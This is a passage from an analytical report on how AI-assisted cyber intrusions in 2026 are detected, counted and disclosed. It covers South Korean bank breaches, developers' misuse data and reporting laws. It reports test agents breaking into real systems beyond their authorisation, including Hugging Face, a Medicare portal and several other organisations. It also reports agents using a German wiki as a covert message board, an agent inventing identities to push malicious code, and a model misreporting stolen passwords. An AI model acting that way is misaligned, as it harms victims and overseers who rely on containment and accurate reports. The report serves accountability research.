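| Welcome Savings Bank, Hyundai Capital | Public by 5 October | Not given | Not given separately |

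The dates for the last five firms show when the public learned of each breach, and each firm may have told the regulator earlier. South Korea's privacy commission opened its own investigation of Shinhan and Yegaram after receiving their reports. It planned to check whether both had met their duties to notify customers and report the breach, according to 최 and 서 (2026), in *개보위, 신한은행·예가람저축은행 해킹 사건 '중요사건' 지정*.

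On 1 October, people following the Shinhan breach first suspected credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries passwords stolen from other services. By that evening, The Korea Herald was calling it an "apparent AI agent-assisted hacking" in the headline of *Some 25,000 customers' info leaked from Shinhan Bank* (2026). Both explanations could be true, since an AI agent can try stolen passwords. If Shinhan had filed a single report on 30 September and never updated it, the official record might have contained only the password theory.

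Park reported on 5 October that investigators had found traces of ARTEX on a server they believed the attacker had used. The site Security Measures Lab reported that the traces were in infrastructure used for the Shinhan attack and that AI use was still unconfirmed (三村 (2026), in *韓国で相次ぐ 金融機関へのサイバー攻撃*). Presumably investigators got an internet address from Shinhan's logs and found the evidence of AI on the machine at that address. If so, they needed the bank's logs to find the server, even though the logs could not show that the attacker used AI.

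Some people inferred that AI was used from the pace of the attacks alone. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, who thought it "highly likely" because people would struggle to attack so many firms within days. But in 2023 the Clop gang stole data from hundreds of organizations in a short time by automating attacks on one flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The Korean attacker, by contrast, got in through different systems at different banks, which strengthens Lim's inference but doesn't confirm it.

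#### CrowdStrike's evidence

The security firm CrowdStrike published much stronger evidence on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) explains how the firm found it. CrowdStrike linked the attacks to a single internet address, where it found a copy of ARTEX and a folder that anyone could open. The folder held a document with instructions in Chinese for an AI model on how to conduct a penetration test, an attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The document also mentioned a second address, in Hong Kong, where other open folders contained ARTEX settings, Claude Code session histories and the notes Claude Code keeps between sessions.

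The targets in these records overlapped with the firms already named in the news. This overlap let investigators link the records to the bank attacks with high confidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which summarises a BleepingComputer article. Public disclosure by the victims therefore helped show that the attacker had used AI. If the banks had kept quiet, CrowdStrike would have had a list of targets but less evidence of which attacks had succeeded.

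The records also show why it is easy to name the wrong model. ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, and the attacker used models from Zhipu AI and xAI in some of the Claude Code sessions. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so a Claude Code history proves that the attacker used AI, but not that the model was Claude.

Identifying the attacker was harder than establishing the use of AI. *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in one chat the user asked for a CV with an age and a home in Guangdong, China, but the age did not match a date of birth given earlier. Reuters called a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter. CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money.

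Asked what AI had enabled this fairly unskilled attacker to do, Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team, answered "All of it" (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). He added that the attacks succeeded because the systems were so badly protected. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but it also had the session records, which are much better evidence for his claim about AI than the speed of the attacks.

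#### From 7 firms to 16, and then 37

On 14 October the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's main financial regulator, raised its count of firms hit from 7 to 16. Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, names the nine additions, including three more lenders, two cryptocurrency businesses and a federation of credit cooperatives. The headline attributes all 16 attacks to AI, but the article calls them "suspected" AI cases. A week after CrowdStrike's report, the regulator was still investigating whether the incidents were connected and whether the attackers had used AI, according to 도 (2026), in *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검*.

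Some of the nine later firms probably came forward themselves, while the regulator found others. The regulator had told firms on 2 October to share the attacker's internet addresses, and by 6 October the authorities had found 33 of them (Smalley, 2026, in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). A firm with that list can search its old logs for a match. Woori Bank did so after learning of the breaches at Shinhan and Kookmin, and found signs of an attempt but no leak. The regulator was also using the addresses to look for more victims, so some firms may have filed a report only after an official called.

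On 4 October the regulator also gave firms a new reason to look for intrusions, warning that it would hold them strictly responsible for similar incidents if it had already shared information about the attack (박, 2026, in *금융위, 연쇄 해킹사태에 全금융권 소집…“유사 사고시 엄정 책임*). The warning could equally have tempted a firm that found an old intrusion to say nothing.

The regulator's emergency review of 555 firms is unlikely to have found many of the nine by itself. By 8 October the regulator had judged 425 firms adequate and found deficiencies at 130. The review covered problems such as missing security updates, unsupported systems and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. A missing update shows only that an attacker could get in. Counting all 130 firms as victims would overstate the known number about eightfold. Still, staff who inspected their systems for the review might have found traces of an intruder.

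The count rose to 20 firms by 29 October, according to 김 (2026) in *금융사 4곳 중 1곳 보안 '미흡'…연쇄 해킹에 취약점 '줄줄이'*. By 3 November, 37 firms had reported 40 incidents. 도 (2026), in *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검*, puts the total at about 473,000 leaked records and about 1 billion won (roughly $745,000) in stolen funds.

A careful record would list all 40 as reported incidents but mark as AI-assisted only those that match the session records of the attacker CrowdStrike described. CrowdStrike's evidence concerns only that attacker's campaign, from late September to early October, and CrowdStrike could not confirm how many organizations the campaign hit. Other attackers may have caused some of the later incidents, with or without AI, and some firms may have found older intrusions because they had finally started looking.

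News reports disagreed even about simpler facts. According to 도, the stolen data often included customers' names, resident registration numbers and account numbers. The Korea Herald's *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026), describing the same announcement, said the data included none of these. Anyone counting incidents from press coverage should be at least as cautious about the label "AI-driven".

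### Surveys and the 80 percent claim

Investigators needed attack servers, 33 addresses and the hacker's carelessness to establish that AI was used in the Korean case. Yet about 60 percent of respondents in Bitdefender's 2026 survey reported experiencing AI-driven social engineering in the past year. In a survey by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, 35 percent of European respondents could not say whether AI-powered attacks had hit their organizations.

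Both results can come from respondents who cannot tell whether AI was used. Suppose 1,000 companies receive fraudulent emails and none can tell whether a model wrote them. If a survey offers only "yes" and "no", 600 respondents may choose "yes" because they have read that criminals use AI. If it also offers "don't know", 350 may choose that instead. The results would differ because the surveys offered different options, and neither would be evidence about the attacks.

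The guess may be right. If a model wrote just 1 percent of fraudulent emails, a company that received 300 of them would have about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one from a model. Almost any large company could then sensibly answer "yes", but that answer is useless for counting intrusions, because most of those emails fail and the respondent cannot tell which ones AI wrote.

Researchers can make a similar mistake with incident records. In 2025 a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, written with the security company Safe Security, examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the 2024 incidents to attackers who used AI, and its title called the attacks themselves "AI-driven". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the paper listed almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without giving evidence. The list included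 Emotet, a criminal malware operation that had been inactive for years. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the 2017 WannaCry attack, also ridiculed the paper. MIT withdrew it from its website.

The paper's main figure would have been misleading even if its list of groups had been correct. If ten gangs each carry out 100 attacks, and eight of the gangs use AI in one attack each, then gangs that use AI are responsible for 80 percent of the attacks. But AI played a part in only 8 of the 1,000 attacks, or 0.8 percent. Counting AI-assisted intrusions requires evidence about each intrusion, not just evidence that the attacker is known to use AI.

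### A blind test

A blind test could show how well investigators recognise AI use from victims' evidence. Researchers would build copies of a typical company network and arrange, say, 100 intrusions, half run by AI agents and half by people. Some of the people should have good scripts, because agents are much harder to tell apart from a well-automated human attacker than from someone typing slowly. Investigators would receive only the logs an ordinary company keeps and would estimate the probability that an agent ran each intrusion.

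Someone who guessed would get about 50 of the 100 right and would get more than 60 right less than once in fifty tries. The two kinds of error matter more than the overall score. If investigators recognised 70 percent of the agents' intrusions but also blamed agents for 20 percent of the human ones, analysts could correct real statistics with a simple formula:

true share = (share blamed on AI − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

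If investigators then blamed agents for 30 percent of real intrusions, the true share would be (30 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20), or 20 percent. The correction works only if real cases resemble those in the test. If investigators are guessing, they blame agents equally often in both groups, so the denominator is zero and the true share can't be estimated from their labels.

Researchers should also test intrusions in which a person ran the attack with advice from a chatbot. Investigators would probably do little better than chance on those. Researchers would need to repeat the whole test at least every year, because attackers will remove telltale strings from their tools and newer agents may make less noise.

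## What AI developers see, disclose and must report

AI developers may hold prompts that victims cannot see, so they are the best witnesses to many AI-assisted intrusions. In 2026, agents that some developers were testing got into other organizations' systems, and someone else's agents got into the systems of at least one developer. Most of these cases became public through voluntary statements or the work of outsiders, because the laws written for AI developers are aimed at much larger disasters.

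### What account logs reveal

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep the user's prompts, the model's answers and a record of the tools an agent used. The developer may learn the target and the aim from the prompts. It can also use them to see that one account is attacking thirty organizations, each of which sees only its own intrusion.

Much of the AI's help comes before the attacker reaches the victim's network. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. At best, the victims of most of these users could have found finished malware, with little to show who or what wrote it.

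The logs are weaker evidence of whether an attack succeeded. If a user copies a program out of a chat and runs it elsewhere, the developer does not see the result. An agent's log shows more, but the agent may be wrong about what it achieved. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude, when misused through Claude Code, sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A developer may therefore need the victim to confirm that an intrusion occurred, and the victim needs the developer's help to recognise that AI was involved.

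Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depend on the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, and up to 35 on how much the model and the product could help. The other 30 depend on the actual or potential harm, so an account can get a high score even if its user hasn't broken into anything. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second.

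Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase, though attackers may well have become more dangerous too. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The share of risky accounts can rise even if their number stays the same. For instance, 100 risky accounts make up 33 percent of a sample of 300. If 120 low-risk users switch to another company's model, the same 100 make up 56 percent of the remaining 180.

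The study also found that MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of techniques used in incident reports, has no entry for an agent that links techniques together and decides what to do next. Using such an agent set apart the group behind the Claude Code campaign, which got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. An incident form limited to ATT&CK techniques would therefore omit the most important fact about the case.

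### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish

Anthropic noticed the Claude Code campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account on 13 November. In between, it banned the accounts, told the affected organizations and contacted the authorities. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic did not name the few that the attackers breached. Guru and colleagues later wrote that the attackers had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

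Some security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' internet addresses or the fingerprints of their files. Without these, other organizations could not search their own logs for the same attackers, the way Woori Bank did in South Korea, and outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. A developer may have good reason to share indicators privately at first, because attackers will change their addresses once they see them published, but that is a weaker reason for withholding them months later.

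OpenAI has published case studies of misuse since February 2024, and by its own count it had banned more than 40 networks by October 2025. Many of them ran scams or propaganda campaigns rather than intrusions. Michael Flossman, OpenAI's head of threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that month that the attackers had gained some efficiency but no new capabilities. About five weeks later, Anthropic described an AI agent doing most of the work in an espionage campaign. Both companies could have been right, because each was describing its own customers.

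Google has a second source of evidence because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates intrusions for victims. A January 2025 report by Google's threat intelligence group described how government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used the company's Gemini model. In November 2025 the group reported on LameHug, malware that used Alibaba's model, so Google could not have discovered it in Gemini's account logs.

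These reports are useful for learning what attackers do with AI, but it is hard to derive a trend from them. Anthropic's study counts accounts, OpenAI counts networks, and Google mostly describes groups and malware. None includes a running count of confirmed intrusions.

### What developers cannot see

When an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own machines, the developer sees none of the prompts and so has nothing to report. Hugging Face benefited from the same privacy when it investigated the July 2026 intrusion into its systems. It first tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so none of the attack data left the company (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*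 (2026)).

When someone resells access to an AI model, the developer can still see the prompts but not who wrote them. A reseller may send requests from hundreds of people through one account, or a thief may sell access to accounts stolen from honest customers. In 2025 Microsoft named members of a group that it said had used stolen credentials to sell access to its AI services. The group's customers mostly wanted to make forbidden images, but hackers could buy access the same way. If the developer noticed a malicious request, it might have only the name of the reseller or of the company whose account was stolen.

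Some attackers divide their work between models, as the one who attacked the South Korean banks did. Each developer may then see only part of the work, and a request to fix a script that logs in to a website looks harmless without the rest. Also, if three developers ban the same attacker and each publishes a case study that doesn't name them, a reader could easily count three attackers.

Developers can miss misuse even when they have all the prompts. In the Mexican case, Anthropic investigated what an outside firm had found. The number of cases a developer publishes therefore depends on how hard it looks for misuse, what outsiders report to it and what it is willing to reveal.

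### Intrusions by developers' own agents

The 2026 intrusions by agents under test or in training had no human attacker, so they should be counted separately from criminals' use of AI. They still show how well developers disclose incidents, because the developers had records of what their agents had done and did not need to identify an unknown attacker. The table gives the dates for the cases in which agents gained access.

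| Case | Intrusion | Developer finds it | Developer tells the victim | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July 2026 | Alert on 19 July, connection found on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI's agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister on 23 September |
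| Anthropic's models at three organizations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, though one was hard to reach | 30 July |
| Anthropic's model at a fourth organization | January 2026 | August | After the August discovery | In a follow-up assessment |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and told law enforcement. When it publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe.

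Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about one of the company's tests. OpenAI then discovered that its agents had taken credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face said its investigation had also found OpenAI's systems. The companies could connect the test to the intrusion so quickly because Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion publicly and kept good records.

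OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigating another alert decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

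OpenAI disclosed the connection one day after finding it. OpenAI (2026) later added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was telling the services' owners directly. But a company has little to gain from silence when its agents' victim has already gone public, so cases that the victim had not noticed are a better test of whether developers disclose.

#### The Medicare portal

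One such case involved Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health insurance scheme. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered the agency's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to show how slowly news of the incident spread.

OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after recording it. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it a week after that.

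Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 23 September. He said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI had told the agency much the same.

#### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for cases in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began on 23 July and by the next day had found three organizations whose real systems its models had entered. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organizations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

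Anthropic told the victims within four days of starting the search, but the earliest of these intrusions happened in April. The intrusions might never have entered any public record if OpenAI's case had not prompted Anthropic to look for them.

The first search also missed a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic described in a later assessment. The search had left out a set of test runs that turned out to have internet access, and Anthropic came across them in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The first search therefore found at most three quarters of the intrusions. Even a developer with complete logs can undercount if it doesn't search all of them.

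#### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also ran such tests between 25 and 28 July, with the agents' internet access deliberately switched on. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that the agents, which used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, took 19 actions that the institute had not approved, in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer who maintains a real software project to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

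The institute published its findings, but a law that binds only developers would not have required it to.

#### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI was slower to acknowledge that its agents had used a German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents made more than 15,000 edits. Anyone may edit the wiki, so this was misuse rather than a clear intrusion. OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

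After the Hugging Face intrusion, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

OpenAI then published a voluntary framework for reporting cases in which its models act against their developers' or users' intentions, along with six first reports. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one of the six cases, a model used exposed credentials without permission while looking for earnings figures. The Medicare case was not among them, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia a week earlier. OpenAI may have had a good reason to leave it out, since the agency had confirmed the flaw only two days before and needed time to fix it, but readers could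 not have known that a more serious case was missing.

Outsiders kept finding more activity by OpenAI's agents. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had traced the agents to a dozen more websites. Two weeks later Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, said it had "strong evidence" of hacking attempts by the agents as early as March, and weaker evidence from November 2025. The earliest activity that OpenAI had disclosed was from 8 May (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). Transluce also found signs of activity until at least 16 September, almost a month after OpenAI had announced stricter controls. The latest attempts, on a cryptocurrency exchange, failed.

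Transluce relied on public traces rather than OpenAI's logs. A follow-up on 30 September, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), used records from urlquery.net, a service that scans web pages, and a Portuguese web archive. The records showed failed hacking attempts on sites run by the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive, but no case in which agents had obtained anything that was not already public. This method can only find agents that used those services, so it gives a minimum count. It is also a less reliable way to identify whose agents they were than a developer's logs. Its great advantage is that it does not need the developer's cooperation.

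OpenAI set the terms for the outside review of the Hugging Face case. It brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits. They had a few days at its offices and could examine only about a week of events. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said that such groups have to keep the company happy to keep their access.

### An intrusion at Anthropic

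In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through another company's software, and had reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet reported that Anthropic had confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said the agents had not reached its model weights (the files that make up a trained model), source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral said it had followed the standards for security research.

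The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's list of what the agents did not reach leaves out salary records, so Cathedral could be right about those and still have overstated the danger. An independent reviewer would need to read the access logs to determine how far the agents got.

The intruder announced that AI was involved, so nobody had to work it out. Real criminals rarely do that, so the case shows very little about whether Anthropic would recognise an attack by a hostile agent. In a count of intrusions, it belongs under security research rather than crime, even if Cathedral broke the programme's rules.

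### What the law requires of developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. Two hypothetical cases, in which nobody is hurt, show the scope of these requirements. In one, a customer uses a developer's model to steal the personal data of 50,000 people from a retailer. In the other, an agent that a developer is testing enters another company's database and copies a few hundred rows.

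| Law | Deadline | Customer's data theft | Developer's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 15 days after discovery | No report | Probably no report |
| RAISE Act (applies from January 2027) | 72 hours | No report | Probably no report |
| EU AI Act (duty since August 2025) and code of practice | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code | Report if the breach is serious and the developer knows of it | Possibly, depending on the model and the harm |

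#### California and New York

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
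- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The theft from the retailer fits none of these. The agent's intrusion in the second case could fit only the last, and only if the agent had also deceived its developer. Even then, the developer could argue that copying a few hundred rows does not show a greater risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like those at Hugging Face and the German wiki.

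New York's law now largely follows California's definitions but has a shorter deadline, and reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered a model acting without a user's request, if this gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. That wording would have fitted the second case better, though the developer could still have disputed the risk. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would narrow it.

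California keeps reports of qualifying incidents confidential, but from 2027 its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary of them every year. Given the thresholds, the first summary could be very short even if attackers are still using AI.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

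The deadlines come from the accompanying code of practice, which is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. It has 10 or 15 days to report most other incidents.

Of the three laws, only the EU's could plausibly cover the theft from the retailer, because it applies even when the model's role is indirect. But the developer would have to learn that the theft had succeeded, and it might see only a customer asking for help with a database. Lawyers could also argue over whether 50,000 stolen records make a breach "serious". The retailer would probably have to report the breach under general data protection law, whatever the developer did.

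Whether the AI Act covers an intrusion by a developer's own agent depends largely on which model the agent used. The Act mainly regulates models that companies have put on the European market, so a developer could argue that it does not cover a prototype used only in-house. An internal prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol, part of OpenAI's commercial line, also took part.

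OpenAI sent the Commission a report about the German wiki, though the Commission would not say when it arrived. The wiki case caused less obvious harm than either hypothetical case, so OpenAI was either being cautious or interpreting its duty to report broadly. The public learned of the report only because journalists asked.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of SB 53 and the EU rules, which found that neither requires developers to report near misses. Neither has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. If a developer's agents entered 40 companies in a year and copied a few hundred rows of data from each, the developer could judge each intrusion too minor to report, although together they would show that the developer could not contain its agents.

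#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

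None of these steps requires companies to report incidents to the government, victims or the public. An auditor might discover an intrusion that a developer had not disclosed, and the coming standards could require companies to log incidents. It would be a mistake to count the accord as a reporting system before those standards appear.

### AI incidents in securities filings

Securities law gives listed companies another reason to disclose problems with their AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works, using 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that provided or used the AI systems involved. The incidents range from dangerous chatbot answers to discrimination by automated systems, and most are not intrusions.

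The researchers used two AI models to sort the incidents and the risks described in the filings into 24 types. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels closely matched a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filings from both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had disclosed that type of risk.

| Was the type of risk disclosed? | Incidents | Share |
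|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The method is lenient toward companies, because a filing that warns in general terms that AI systems may have security flaws counts as disclosing that type of risk even if it never mentions the incident. The researchers found that companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of the specific incidents, or fewer than about 38 of the 1,901. Only about 1 percent of incidents led a company to add details of the incident to its description of the risk.

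The choice of 24 types affects the main result. With seven broader categories, the share of incidents whose risk the companies never disclosed falls from 50 to 42 percent. If any mention of harm from AI counts as disclosure, the share falls to 26 percent.

Companies' filings covered 67 percent of system failures, a group that includes attacks on AI systems, but only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this gap to the materiality test, since a failure that costs the company money matters to investors, while harm to other people matters to them only if it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost sales.

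The 67 percent figure can't be assumed to apply to AI-assisted intrusions, because the classification puts attacks on AI systems and attacks carried out with AI under different types. A theft by a developer's customer belongs to the second type, and the victim suffers most of the harm. By the study's reasoning, a developer's filings are likely to leave out harm of this kind. The study also covers only companies registered with the SEC, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic for nearly all of the period because both were privately held.

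## Do penalties or protections bring in more reports?

A company that learns of an intrusion can report it or hope nobody finds out. Lawmakers can discourage silence with fines and audits, or encourage reporting with confidentiality and limits on lawsuits. A short calculation shows how far one approach can replace the other.

### The calculation

Let R be the cost of reporting an incident, including lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. Let q be the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, and F the penalty for having hidden it. A company that stays silent pays R + F only if the secret comes out, so silence costs q(R + F) on average. Reporting is cheaper when

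R < q(R + F), which is the same as F > R(1 − q)/q

The figures in this table are invented.

| Cost of reporting (R) | Chance of discovery (q) | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 50% | $5 million |
| $5 million | 20% | $20 million |
| $2.5 million | 20% | $10 million |
| $5 million | 5% | $95 million |

Halving the cost of reporting halves the penalty needed to make organizations report. Taking a dollar off that cost has the same effect as adding four dollars to the penalty when the chance of discovery is 20 percent, and nineteen dollars when it is 5 percent. Protections are therefore most useful for the intrusions that outsiders are least likely to discover, such as an AI agent's quiet theft of source code.

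Raising the chance of discovery from 5 to 50 percent cuts the required penalty from $95 million to $5 million. An AI developer that told the authorities which organizations a banned user had attacked would raise that chance for each of them.

Without a penalty, the condition becomes R < qR, which is never true if reporting costs anything. Organizations will report voluntarily only if they get some benefit that outweighs the cost, such as help removing the intruder.

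Amir, Levi and Livne found that share prices fell 0.7 percent after companies disclosed an attack and 3.6 percent after outsiders discovered one that had been withheld. For a company worth $1 billion, those falls come to $7 million and $36 million. By this rough calculation, withholding an attack has a lower expected loss than disclosing it only if the chance of discovery is below about 19 percent. The real break-even point is probably higher, because the disclosed attacks were milder and disclosing a severe one would have lowered the share price by more than 0.7 percent.

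### What the calculation leaves out

Managers decide whether to report an intrusion, and their interests differ from the company's. A security chief who expects to lose their job if the intrusion is reported, and to have left before anyone discovers it, gains from silence even if the company loses. Some insiders may also profit from a delay. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes a study in which insiders sold more shares than usual before the reported discovery date in 24 percent of incidents. Trading volume averaged about $1 million. Some of those insiders probably knew of the incident before that date.

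The calculation also holds only if the company knows what happened, but a heavier penalty for hiding an incident gives the company more reason to stop investigating before it finds an incident.

The penalty also has to be smaller for companies that confess late than for those that investigators catch. Suppose a company has kept quiet for six months and the law punishes a late confession as heavily as getting caught. Confessing means a certain loss of R + F, while continued silence means an expected loss of only q times that amount, so no fine, however large, would make the company come forward.

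### Audits and fines in a formal model

Laube and Böhme (2015) found the same threshold with a more detailed model in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*. Two firms each decide how much to spend on security and whether to report breaches, and an attack on one can spread to the other. The authority uses reports to warn the other firm, which makes attacks less likely to spread. It also audits firms at random, and an audit always finds any breach that occurred.

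In the model, fines of any size bring in no reports without audits, because only an audit exposes a hidden breach. With audits, firms report once the chance of an audit reaches R/(R + F), where R is the cost of reporting and F is the fine. If the two are equal, the authority must audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so at that rate a law covering all of them would have required about 40,000 audits in each period.

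A higher fine would allow fewer audits, but an auditor cannot tell a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Laube and Böhme assume that firms miss 20 percent of breaches, which they consider optimistic. Suppose the authority sets the fine at nine times the cost of reporting, R, and audits one firm in ten. An honest firm that missed a breach then has a one in ten chance of paying 10R. With the smaller fine and audits of half the firms, it would have a one in two chance of paying 2R. The average loss for such firms is R either way, so the higher fine reduces the number of audits but concentrates the same loss on fewer honest firms.

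Even a scheme that brings in reports can cost society more than it saves. In the model, the law is worthwhile when attacks spread easily, reporting is cheap, firms notice most breaches and the authority gives useful warnings. Laube and Böhme know of no evidence that authorities are that useful. AI probably strengthens the case for such a law in one way and weakens it in another. Warnings are worth more when AI agents attack hundreds of organizations in days, but agents that avoid security sensors leave more victims unaware of breaches, and audits would expose those victims to penalties.

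*Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) finds that firms under a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although the way the authority enforces the duty can shift the balance. This is wasteful for society, but the extra detection helps anyone counting intrusions. The finding also seems to contradict the worry that companies will avoid investigating. The incentive probably depends on whether a firm can be fined for breaches it missed, which gives it a reason to look, or only for those it knew about, which gives it a reason not to.

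### Real penalties

Few actual penalties come near the thresholds. The table shows how likely discovery would have to be for each penalty to make reporting cheaper than not reporting, assuming that reporting would have cost each company $5 million.

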